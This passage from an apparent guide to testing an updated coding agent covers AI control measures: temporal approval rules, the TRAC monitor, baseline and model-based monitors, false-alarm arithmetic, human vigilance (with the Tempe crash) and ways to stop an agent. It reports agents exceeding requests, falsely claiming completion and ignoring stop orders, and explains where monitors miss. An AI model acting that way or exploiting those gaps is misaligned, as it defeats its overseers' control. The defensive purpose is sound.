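The square means "at every step", the arrow means "requires", and the diamond means "now or at some earlier step". This rule is too weak because once a colleague has approved one change, the condition stays true for the rest of the session and allows every later push.

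The corrected rule is that before the agent pushes a change, a colleague must have approved that exact change, and the agent must not have pushed it since the approval:

□ ∀c (push(c) → ●(¬push(c) S approved(c)))

Here ∀c means "for every change c", ● means "at the previous step", ¬ means "not" and S means "since". The two rules give different results on the same events:

| Step | Event | Weak rule | Corrected rule |
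|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A colleague approves change A | No push to check | No push to check |
| 2 | The agent pushes A | Allowed | Allowed |
| 3 | The agent pushes B, which nobody has approved | Allowed | Violation |
| 4 | A colleague removes A from the main branch, and the agent pushes it again | Allowed | Violation |
| 5 | A colleague approves C | No push to check | No push to check |
| 6 | The agent edits C and pushes the result | Allowed | Violation |

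The last violation depends on how the team identifies a change. If the identifier c is a hash of the change's contents, any edit after approval produces a new identifier, which needs its own approval. The team can also make approvals expire. Kekatos and colleagues wrote an example in which consent to export data lasted 24 hours. Their monitor accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one 48 hours after.

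The team can't tell dangerous departures from ordinary variation unless the record contains the approvals and their times. The team should take both from the code host, because the agent's account of what a colleague approved may be wrong.

According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, basic temporal logic cannot express a limit on a rate over a moving window because it cannot add up numbers. To raise an alert when more than 5% of the past hour's commands fail, the team needs a richer logic or a short program that counts.

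### TRAC: a model labels the events and a program applies the rule

Software can easily recognise a push, but many other events are harder to recognise. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes a family of algorithms for this called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). At each step, a labeller, which can be a language model, decides which basic facts are true. An ordinary program then works out what the rule still requires.

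Under the push rule for a single change, the remaining requirement is initially "no push until an approval". Once a colleague approves the change, the agent may push it. After the push, the original requirement applies again. If the agent pushes while that requirement is in force, TRAC reports the violation and the steps that led to it. A variant of TRAC then resets the rule so that it can detect further violations.

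Alamdari and colleagues prove that if every label is correct, no later event could undo a violation that TRAC reports. Wrong labels break this guarantee. A missed approval causes a false alarm, and a missed push hides a violation. For the push rule, the team can avoid most labelling errors by taking labels from the code host's records instead of from a model.

To test TRAC, the researchers had agents deliver packages by truck, cook a meal and measure a temperature in simulated environments, under rules such as "load this package at most once". They compared TRAC with language models that read the log and the rules and judged compliance directly. Over 40 runs, TRAC had the best combined score in all three environments for finding violations and avoiding false alarms. Even with a small model as its labeller, it beat the largest models acting as judges.

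Giving the judges the correct label for every step did not reliably improve their results, so much of their difficulty lay in reasoning about the order of events. Labelling was also difficult in the truck environment, where the models labelled only 77% to 79% of facts correctly, compared with 98% to 99% in the science environment. The researchers used TRAC itself, with perfect labels, to determine the right answers, so the comparison doesn't test whether the formulas captured what the rule writers meant.

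In a second experiment, models read artificial logs and decided whether one event had followed another. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about 10 steps apart, and their accuracy was close to chance at longer distances. The strongest models handled this simple rule at up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy declined in the same way when the rule was complicated. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have been superseded, and they had no tools. A newer model that can write and run its own checking program might do much better.

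Another version of TRAC tries to prevent violations. It samples several possible continuations from the agent's model and estimates the chance of a violation in the next three steps. If the chance is too high, TRAC can choose the best of five alternative actions, remind the model of the rule, or pass the step to a model whose only instruction is to follow the rules. At least one of these methods reduced violations for every model in every environment, without a significant loss in task performance. But the sampling adds many model calls. The sampled continuations also contain no real tool results, so the forecasts may be poor for a coding agent, whose next step often depends on the outcome of a test.

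*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes AGENT-C, which prevents violations by restricting what the model can write. The paper reports that agents followed the rules in 100% of cases on its benchmarks. This result covers only the rules that someone wrote down, and AGENT-C would enforce the weak approval rule as strictly as the corrected one.

### Comparison with a baseline

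A baseline can reveal problems that no rule covers. To build one, the programmer groups the bug reports in version 1's logs by type. For each type, the programmer records the number of tool calls per report, the share of calls that went to each tool, and how often one tool followed another. The programmer then sets a normal range for each measure, for example from the 1st to the 99th percentile, and lists every network destination that version 1 contacted.

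A team can sometimes detect dangerous departures without access to the agent's internals. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that collects tool calls at a gateway and profiles normal behaviour from their inputs, outputs and order. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) compares several methods, including one that examines multiple measures together. A run might stay within the limit for each measure but still combine them in an unusual way, such as somewhat high spending with very few tool calls.

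This method inevitably produces false alarms. A range from the 1st to the 99th percentile excludes 2% of ordinary reports. If the programmer watches ten unrelated measures, about 18% of ordinary reports will fall outside at least one range.

An intended update makes many more actions unusual, because part of the old baseline no longer applies. Version 1 had no shell, so every shell command by version 2 is unusual. Changing existing tools can have a similar effect, as it did in the Qwen Code release that rewrote the search tools.

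Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how badly unfamiliar tools can affect a detector. They trained detectors on recorded tool calls, then masked the names of more and more tools. When every tool was unfamiliar, one detector's false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%, and another's from 4.5% to 74%. Randomly hiding some tool names during training kept the second detector's false alarm rate between 5% and 7%, but the detector still became worse at telling attacks from harmless runs.

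The team should not simply build a new baseline from version 2's first live runs, because any fault in those runs would then count as normal. It can instead treat each measure according to what the update should change:

| Measure | Expected effect of the update | Baseline for the live test |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, running time and spending per report | Some change, because of the new model and the shell | Version 2's replay and sandbox runs, after a person has read them |
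| Types of shell command | All new | The same runs, plus the written limits |
| Network destinations | None, unless the new library release needs one | Version 1's list, plus any address the reviewer has approved |
| Credential files opened, and writes outside the repository | None | Version 1's records |

Even an unexpected change may be harmless. *MCPShield* (2026) describes a system that compares recent behaviour with a baseline and looks for signals such as new web domains, new processes and reads of sensitive files. A model scores the changes and is told not to treat a change as malicious in itself. It should give a high score only if the behaviour conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects.

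Gradual change causes a different problem, because a rolling baseline shifts along with it. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) simulated an agent whose share of calls to safe tools fell steadily from 75% to 15%, although every action stayed within the rules. One detector used a rolling window of 30 steps as its baseline. The share fell by only about seven percentage points over 30 steps, and chance alone can easily cause a larger difference between two windows of that length. The bug-report team should therefore keep a fixed baseline for the whole live test.

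### A second model as monitor

A second model can flag an action that breaks no written rule and has no history to compare it with. If a user asks version 2 to close one bug report and it closes 40 similar ones, the second model can flag that the user did not ask for this. But each check requires a model call and delays the agent if it has to wait for the verdict. The verdicts can also vary. When Abbasi and colleagues repeated about 500 checks with each of two models, the conclusion was the same 97% of the time.

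Auto mode uses such a monitor for actions that its fixed rules don't already allow. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so the agent can't use them to persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, and the results because they may contain hostile text. Including them also made the monitor worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

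In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. This is close to the mistake in the weak approval rule. The bug-report team should therefore use the corrected rule to decide on pushes, and a model for cases the team can't reduce to a rule.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that models are also poor at noticing when an agent falsely claims to have finished a task. For the same amount of human review, simple text classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims as the best model judge. For the bug-report agent, rerunning the tests is better than trusting either method.

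### When acceptable actions add up to harm

Suppose version 2 reads a bug report that contains a customer's address, copies the details into a test file and opens a pull request. Each action is part of its job, but if the repository is public, together they publish the address. OpenAI's long-running model went wrong in a similar way.

Kekatos and colleagues describe two recorded banking runs that contain the same three calls, which read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the legitimate run, the payee appears in the past transactions, while in the other, the payee's account number appears only in an attacker's email. A monitor that examines only the final call cannot tell the two runs apart.

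Monitors of whole trajectories deal with this in several ways:

- **Remembering facts.** Once version 2 has opened a file of customer data, the monitor marks the session and requires approval before anything leaves the company.
- **Judging connected actions together.** Auto mode treats a chain of shell commands as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor considers what the script does.
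- **Counting.** If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, it stops the agent and turns to the user.
- **Reading the full record.** When a subagent finishes, auto mode's monitor reviews all its actions before the result goes back to the main agent.

The warning may still come late. Kekatos and colleagues also applied their five general rules to 483 attacks from STAC, a benchmark of harmful sequences built from calls that look harmless. The rules flagged the final, harmful step in 71.8% of the attacks, but gave a warning before that step in only 11.8%. A monitor could still block the final step if it checked each action before it ran, rather than reading the trajectory afterwards.

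The TRAC experiments suggest that longer trajectories also give a model more text to misread. It is therefore safer for ordinary code to track important facts, such as whether version 2 has opened customer data, and give them to the model with each new action.

### Why most alerts can be false

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) defines a monitor's miss rate as the share of misbehaviour it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate as the share of harmless behaviour it flags. The programmer cannot predict from these rates alone how many alerts will be real, because that also depends on how common misbehaviour is.

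Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises 9 real alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts are real. Reviewing all 109 alerts at ten minutes each takes a person about 18 hours, and one harmful session still goes unnoticed. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

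Many published tests of monitors hide this effect because they contain a far higher share of attacks than real work would. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. In their own tests, one detector scored a random attack higher than a random harmless run 88% of the time. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, that detector would raise about 12 false alerts for every correct one.

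They also tested AlignmentCheck, a published set of instructions for a monitoring model, on AgentDojo and AgentDrift, a benchmark of artificial trajectories. The table applies AlignmentCheck's measured rates, and those of the five general rules on AgentDojo, to the same 10,000 sessions.

| Monitor and benchmark | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Alerts | Real alerts | Review time |
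|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 1% | 109 | 9 | 18 hours |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88% | 3.8% | 388 | 9 | 65 hours |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87% | 31.3% | 3,136 | 9 | 523 hours |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 90% | 17.3% | 1,737 | 9 | 290 hours |
| Five general rules, AgentDojo | 70% | 29.3% | 2,934 | 7 | 489 hours |

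Reviewing the alarms from the same monitor and model would take eight times as long at AgentDrift's false alarm rates as at AgentDojo's. AgentDrift includes many harmless runs designed to look suspicious, so its false alarm rates may be higher than a company would see. Both benchmarks focus on outside attacks, so the rates may not apply to an agent's own mistakes. A team therefore has to measure its monitor's rates on its own agent's work.

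### Do staged checks solve the problem?

A common reply to this arithmetic is that a fast, sensitive check can run first and a slower one can examine only what the first flags, so a person need not review every alert. In auto mode, the monitoring model first gives a quick yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the same model reconsiders the action, this time reasoning in writing. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few actions, the true miss rate after both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

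A second stage can only dismiss alerts, so it can't catch harmful sessions that the first stage missed. Suppose the team adds a second stage to the invented monitor, and this stage dismisses 95% of the false alerts and 10% of the real ones. A person can then review the remaining 13 or so alerts in about two hours instead of 18, but the system misses about two of the ten harmful sessions instead of one. The second stage will save less time if both stages tend to mistake the same harmless sessions for harmful ones.

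A false-alarm rate per action can also understate how many sessions are affected. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of tool calls and a session has 50 of them, about 18% of harmless sessions will have at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. In auto mode, a false alarm rarely needs a person's time, because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way. A team that wants to stop the live test at every alert would need a much lower rate.

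Anthropic later reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a study, far more than the human testers did. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested auto mode with artificial attacks. The monitor's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode did much worse in an outside stress test of 253 actions, missing 81% of those that exceeded the user's authority and blocking 19.8% of the acceptable ones. The testers deliberately varied how clearly the user stated the request and how much an action could affect. Part of the gap may come from unclear consent, the weakness Anthropic itself had identified. Auto mode also allows file edits inside the project without consulting the monitor. Neither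 miss rate reliably predicts how a monitor would perform on the bug-report agent.

With only 100 reports a week, the team can review alerts on a larger share of them than a large company could. A false alarm rate of 1% per report would produce about one false alert a week. Confirming that the rate is that low is harder. By the rule of three, even a monitor that raises no alerts on 100 harmless reports could still have a false alarm rate as high as 3%. To estimate the miss rate, the team can plant forbidden actions in copies of recorded trajectories and count how many the monitor misses.

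## Can a watching person step in before harm is done?

A person watching an agent can usually stop it if it goes wrong slowly, but not if it does its damage in a single command. An alert or a suspicious line on the screen prevents harm only if the programmer can respond in time.

### How long an intervention takes

The programmer has to notice that something has happened, understand what it means, decide whether to stop the agent, and stop it. This prevents harm only if

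notice + understand + decide + act < time to harm

The time to harm runs from the first visible sign of trouble to the moment when nobody can prevent the damage any more.

Suppose version 2 starts one shell command every three seconds and one of them is dangerous. This table uses invented times for a programmer who is already looking at the screen.

| Step | What the programmer does | Time taken | Running total | Further commands started |
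|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees a new entry in the list of events | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 1 |
| Understand | Reads the command and the model's stated reason for it | 9 seconds | 14 seconds | 4 |
| Decide | Judges whether the risk justifies ending the run | 3 seconds | 17 seconds | 5 |
| Act | Gives the order to stop, and the processes end | 3 seconds | 20 seconds | 6 |

A dangerous command that deletes a small directory finishes within a second, so even a programmer who reacted twice as fast would be too late to stop it. Only permissions, network rules or a check that runs before the command can prevent harm this quick.

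A longer sequence of commands gives some warning. Suppose a version 2 without the team's restrictions searches for access tokens, opens a file that contains one, writes a script that uses it, and runs the script to change the shared code. The search is a warning sign, but the script runs only nine seconds later. To give the programmer the full 20 seconds, the harness would have to leave about seven seconds between commands. A report that needs 60 commands would then take seven minutes instead of three, which is an acceptable delay during a test.

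The pace in this example is realistic. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each message from a Claude Code user set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Together these figures suggest an action every four or five seconds, though this combines an average with a median. The agent wrote about 2,400 words per stretch, which would take roughly ten minutes to read. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of ways agents fail their users, includes cases where the user regains control only after a consequential action has begun or finished.

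### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car driven by Uber's experimental software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The crash is one of the best-documented failures of a human supervisor in a live software test. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

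| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing the classification | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back from braking | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
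| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely saw them.

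Uber had deliberately added the one-second delay before emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It relied on the operator to take over in a real emergency, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. When the alert finally sounded, it was too late for anyone to act on it. A monitor for a coding agent has the same problem if it gives no warning until a problem is certain, because the delay leaves the programmer less time to step in. The bug-report team has an easier choice than Uber did, since pausing an agent over a false alarm is much less dangerous than braking hard in traffic.

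The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward it, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She began to steer within about a second of looking up, so the fatal delay was in noticing the danger.

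Uber, her employer, had made that failure more likely and more dangerous. About five months earlier, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year, so the true number may have been higher. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

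Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, because the two systems could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking switched on, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber was therefore relying on one person's attention after removing two safeguards that could have made up for a lapse.

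NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. One crash isn't enough to determine how much each factor mattered. The operator broke a clear rule, so her case differs from that of someone who tries to pay attention and fails. Still, NTSB considers prolonged distraction a typical effect of relying on automation that rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times with the software in control.

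### Why attention fades

The psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the modern study of sustained attention to his 1948 experiments, in which people became less likely to detect brief targets the longer they watched. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) calls this decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still disagree about its cause.

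Vigilance can decline early. The review *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a 15% fall in detection over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15.

How well people sustain their attention also depends on the task. In an experiment in *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, people had to withhold their response to certain signals. When the task was demanding, their accuracy fell from 59% to 50% over four blocks, and time on the task accounted for about 12% of the variation within people's scores. When the task was easier, accuracy stayed at around 65%. These were laboratory tasks with simple signals, so the figures are only a rough guide to how long a programmer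 can watch an agent.

A person can miss more targets because they have lost sensitivity, the ability to tell a target from harmless background, or because they have adopted a stricter criterion, meaning they need to be surer before responding. Suppose a programmer at first stops 90% of dangerous commands and 10% of harmless ones, but an hour later stops only 75% of the dangerous ones. If the programmer has lost sensitivity, they might still stop 10% of the harmless commands. If only the criterion has changed, the standard model of such decisions predicts that they will stop about 3% of them.

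*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes evidence that much of the decline comes from people needing stronger evidence before they respond, perhaps because they lose motivation or want to avoid mistakes. A rest may restore a programmer's sensitivity to problems, but a programmer who has become reluctant to stop the agent may need a clear rule about when to do so. The bug-report team can look for the difference by counting unnecessary stops as well as missed ones.

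Over-reliance can weaken supervision even when the person isn't tired. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that partly explains this: people who supervise a machine instead of doing the work lose the experience they need to step in when it fails. The NTSB adds that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. A programmer testing an update may have watched version 1 work well for months, and so may trust version 2 before seeing evidence that it is reliable.

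### What users approve and when they interrupt

In Anthropic's study of February 2026, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped.)

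Anthropic interprets this as people changing how they supervise, from checking each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures would look the same if agents went wrong more often when nobody approved their actions. Some users may also have turned off approvals because they disliked the default setting rather than because their trust had grown.

The study does not establish how many interruptions came in time to prevent harm. In 32% of cases, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing harm was not among the common reasons, although some corrections may have prevented it. Anthropic used its own model to classify these reasons.

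People may often intervene after the fact. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions. When an agent did more than the developer had asked, the developer took over the work in 13.3% of cases, a higher rate than for any other type of problem. According to the paper, this is because undoing unwanted work by hand is easier than describing what to undo. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, the agents rarely signalled uncertainty, and users typically caught errors only when they actively inspected the output.

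### Anthropic's test of manual approval

In an August 2026 post, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The company therefore also tested what people do when a command is dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect because only the text had changed. Anthropic then tested auto mode's monitor on the same commands.

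| Result | Commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode blocked it | 137 |
| Only auto mode blocked it | 800 |
| Only the tester blocked it | 6 |
| Neither blocked it | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change. The human check would have added little to auto mode, since the testers caught six of the 116 commands that it missed.

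Anthropic was measuring its own product, and a week later it made that product the default for many customers. The testers had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than a programmer protecting a company's code. The post also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in this experiment, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. These objections weaken the comparison between people and software more than they weaken the finding about people. The testers' lack of a stake was the same throughout, so it can't easily explain the drop after 50 prompts.

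Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic advises people to review the agent's actions during high-stakes changes to systems in use.

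### An independent study of programmers and a faulty agent

Dissanayake and colleagues, who had no product to sell, tested supervision with 36 people who had at least basic Python skills. Each participant used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an obvious fault that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent fault that the checks did not detect. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions.

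The participants found and fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, compared with 57% for advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

Most participants tried to check the code. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did more than run the supplied checks, but what they did often could not have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it calculated a customer's balance. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the fault but did not realise what it meant.

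Participants who fixed a silent fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Nobody watching version 2 run one command every three seconds can examine its code that closely, so the programmer should watch for forbidden or irreversible actions during the run and leave code quality to the pull request review.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed a silent fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, so the size of this difference is very uncertain. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, and participants judged finished code instead of stopping an agent while it was working.

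### Approving each action or watching and interrupting

The best argument for requiring approval of each action is that it removes the time limit on stepping in. Nothing runs until someone answers, so a distracted programmer delays the work without letting it go wrong. This works for a deletion that takes half a second as well as for a slow leak of data.

The main argument against asking a person to approve each command is that people stop reading the prompts. If version 2 needs 25 shell commands per report, the programmer would see 500 prompts over the 20 reports in the first stage of the test. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings over time and did not always understand the requests they saw. People also turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic's August post, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions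 start with the permission checks bypassed. And someone who judges one command at a time can easily approve a harmful sequence of harmless-looking steps.

A programmer who watches and interrupts is free to follow the whole task. Anthropic argues in its February study that people can oversee an agent well without approving each step, if they can step in at the important moments. The Tempe operator was behind the wheel with the brake within reach, but that was not enough to prevent the harm. The argument holds only if the person is paying attention and the harm is slow enough to interrupt.

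Agents can also stop by themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments, so a programmer cannot count on a new version to ask before it takes a harmful action.

The choice between the two methods depends mostly on whether someone can undo the action. Anthropic's model classified only 0.8% of the actions in its February sample of tool calls as irreversible. If version 2's shell commands were similar, the programmer would have to approve about four of the 500, which is far more realistic than carefully reviewing them all. The real share could be quite different, because the sample covered many kinds of agent and Anthropic could not see everything its customers' systems did.

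When **pausing before consequential actions**, the harness runs routine commands but holds any that would be hard to undo, such as publishing a pull request or deleting a branch, until a person approves them. The prompt should contain the exact command, what it will change, and whether anyone can reverse it. If nobody answers, the command does not run. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a survey of 21 experienced users, in which 11 preferred to check in at key milestones and two preferred to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. The survey is evidence of how much interruption people will tolerate, but it doesn't show whether they would catch a harmful command.

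People may also think harder about a plan than about a single permission request. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably turned down over taste, not danger, but the higher rate suggests that people read them.

The bug-report team plans to require approvals in the first stage and only watch in the second. Before the second stage, the team should check everything version 2 is still allowed to do for actions that could cause lasting harm in less than 20 seconds. It should block those actions or keep requiring approval for them.

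### Remedies for inattention

A programmer who receives many false alarms will learn to dismiss them, so the team should reserve interruptions for events that need a decision. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that its automatic reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. The reviewer first explains the problem to the agent, which can often find a safer way, and only about 7% of chats interrupt the user. These are the company's own figures, and a low interruption rate doesn't prove that users were alerted to the right events. An alert should also arrive early enough for the programmer to act. If it can't, the software should pause the agent before asking the programmer.

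**Short shifts.** After the Tempe crash, Uber limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift and required a break after two. The laboratory studies suggest that attention may decline much sooner. The bug-report agent is limited to 30 minutes per report, so two programmers can change places after every report. If all 20 reports in a stage ran to the limit, the two would share ten hours of watching. At one command every three seconds, a programmer would still see up to 600 commands in a 30-minute turn, which is another reason to slow the agent down.

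Uber also went back to two operators, one to watch the road and the other to record events and act as a backup. NTSB says the second operator provides another chance to detect a hazard and reminds the first what the job requires. If two people each caught 39% of faults independently, together they would catch about 63%. The real gain is likely to be smaller because people tend to miss the same difficult faults, and each may assume that the other is watching. Giving them separate duties helps. One programmer can keep watching version 2 while the other investigates an alert, whereas a lone supervisor would have to look away from the screen to investigate.

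**Checks on the supervisor.** Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. The NTSB judged that the cameras and the second operator begin to address the failures of oversight, but it did not measure their effect. Such a camera could detect a programmer looking at a phone, but it would be less useful for detecting one who reads without understanding. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements and found no reliable difference between those who fixed a silent fault and those who missed it.

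**Planted test alerts.** The team can occasionally show the programmer a dangerous command that version 2 never issued, as Anthropic did with its testers, and record whether and how quickly the programmer stops the run. The command must only be displayed, never run. These tests give the team measured response times to replace the invented ones in the calculation above. They may also keep the programmer alert by making dangerous commands seem less rare, but attention fades quickly after a visible failure, so the tests would probably have to be frequent.

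Planted alerts may make a programmer hesitate over a real alert, suspecting a test. The rule should therefore be to stop the agent every time and check afterwards whether the command was real. Estimating how often programmers catch bad commands also takes many trials. A programmer who stops all of 20 planted commands could still miss up to 14% of real ones, and one who stops 10 of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

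## How is the agent stopped and its work undone?

When the programmer orders version 2 to stop, the order has to reach everything version 2 has started, including jobs on other machines. Once everything has stopped, the programmer must put version 1 back and repair what version 2 changed. Repairs made earlier are unreliable because the system is still changing.

### Five ways to stop an agent

The table runs roughly from the weakest method to the strongest.

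| Method | What carries it out | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| A message asking the agent to stop | The model, if it notices and complies | Everything |
| A pause in the harness | The harness | Commands already under way, background processes, scheduled jobs, other agents |
| Killing the processes | The operating system | Scheduled jobs, work on other machines, other agents |
| Revoking the credentials | The services that accept them | Local processes, requests already accepted, anything that uses another credential |
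| Cutting the network | A firewall outside the agent's machine | Local processes, jobs already under way elsewhere, agents on other machines |

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested how well a message stops a running agent. Agents ran a harmless server check and received an order to halt after their first or second command. Agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not stop in any of 40 runs. In 20 of those runs the order appeared in a command's output, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other 20 it appeared in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it but finished the task anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs. These are old models, and newer ones may comply more often. Because compliance differs between models, updating an agent's model can change whether a stop message works.

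Munirathinam also had the harness end the agent's loop as soon as the order appeared. This worked in all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23% of runs when the same task relied on the models to follow the order. Ending the loop prevents further tool calls, but a command that is already running can continue.

Some actions can also take effect while the harness is paused for approval. Suppose version 2 asks to delete a branch and post a comment in the same step. The harness asks the programmer to approve the deletion, but posts the comment before the programmer answers. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found this fault in all five of the agent frameworks he tested that ask for approval before an action. With real models, an action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This did not happen in ordinary customer-service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a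 time.

Khan also found tools that finished their work after the framework had reported a cancellation or a timeout. In LangGraph, a widely used framework, resuming after a pause could repeat an action that had already taken effect. His remedy is a separate gate that holds each action until someone decides whether to allow it. The gate blocked every violation in his tests and added about a millisecond per change, but it can hold only actions that pass through it.

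The operating system can kill a process whatever the model does. On Linux, however, killing the harness does not automatically kill the programs it started. The team can start version 2 in a control group, a kernel feature that keeps a process and its descendants together, and kill the whole group with one command. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that shuts down an idle sandbox only after every descendant process has ended. A scheduled job can survive the kill command because it runs outside the group. Turning off the virtual machine stops the job, but the job may start again when the machine restarts.

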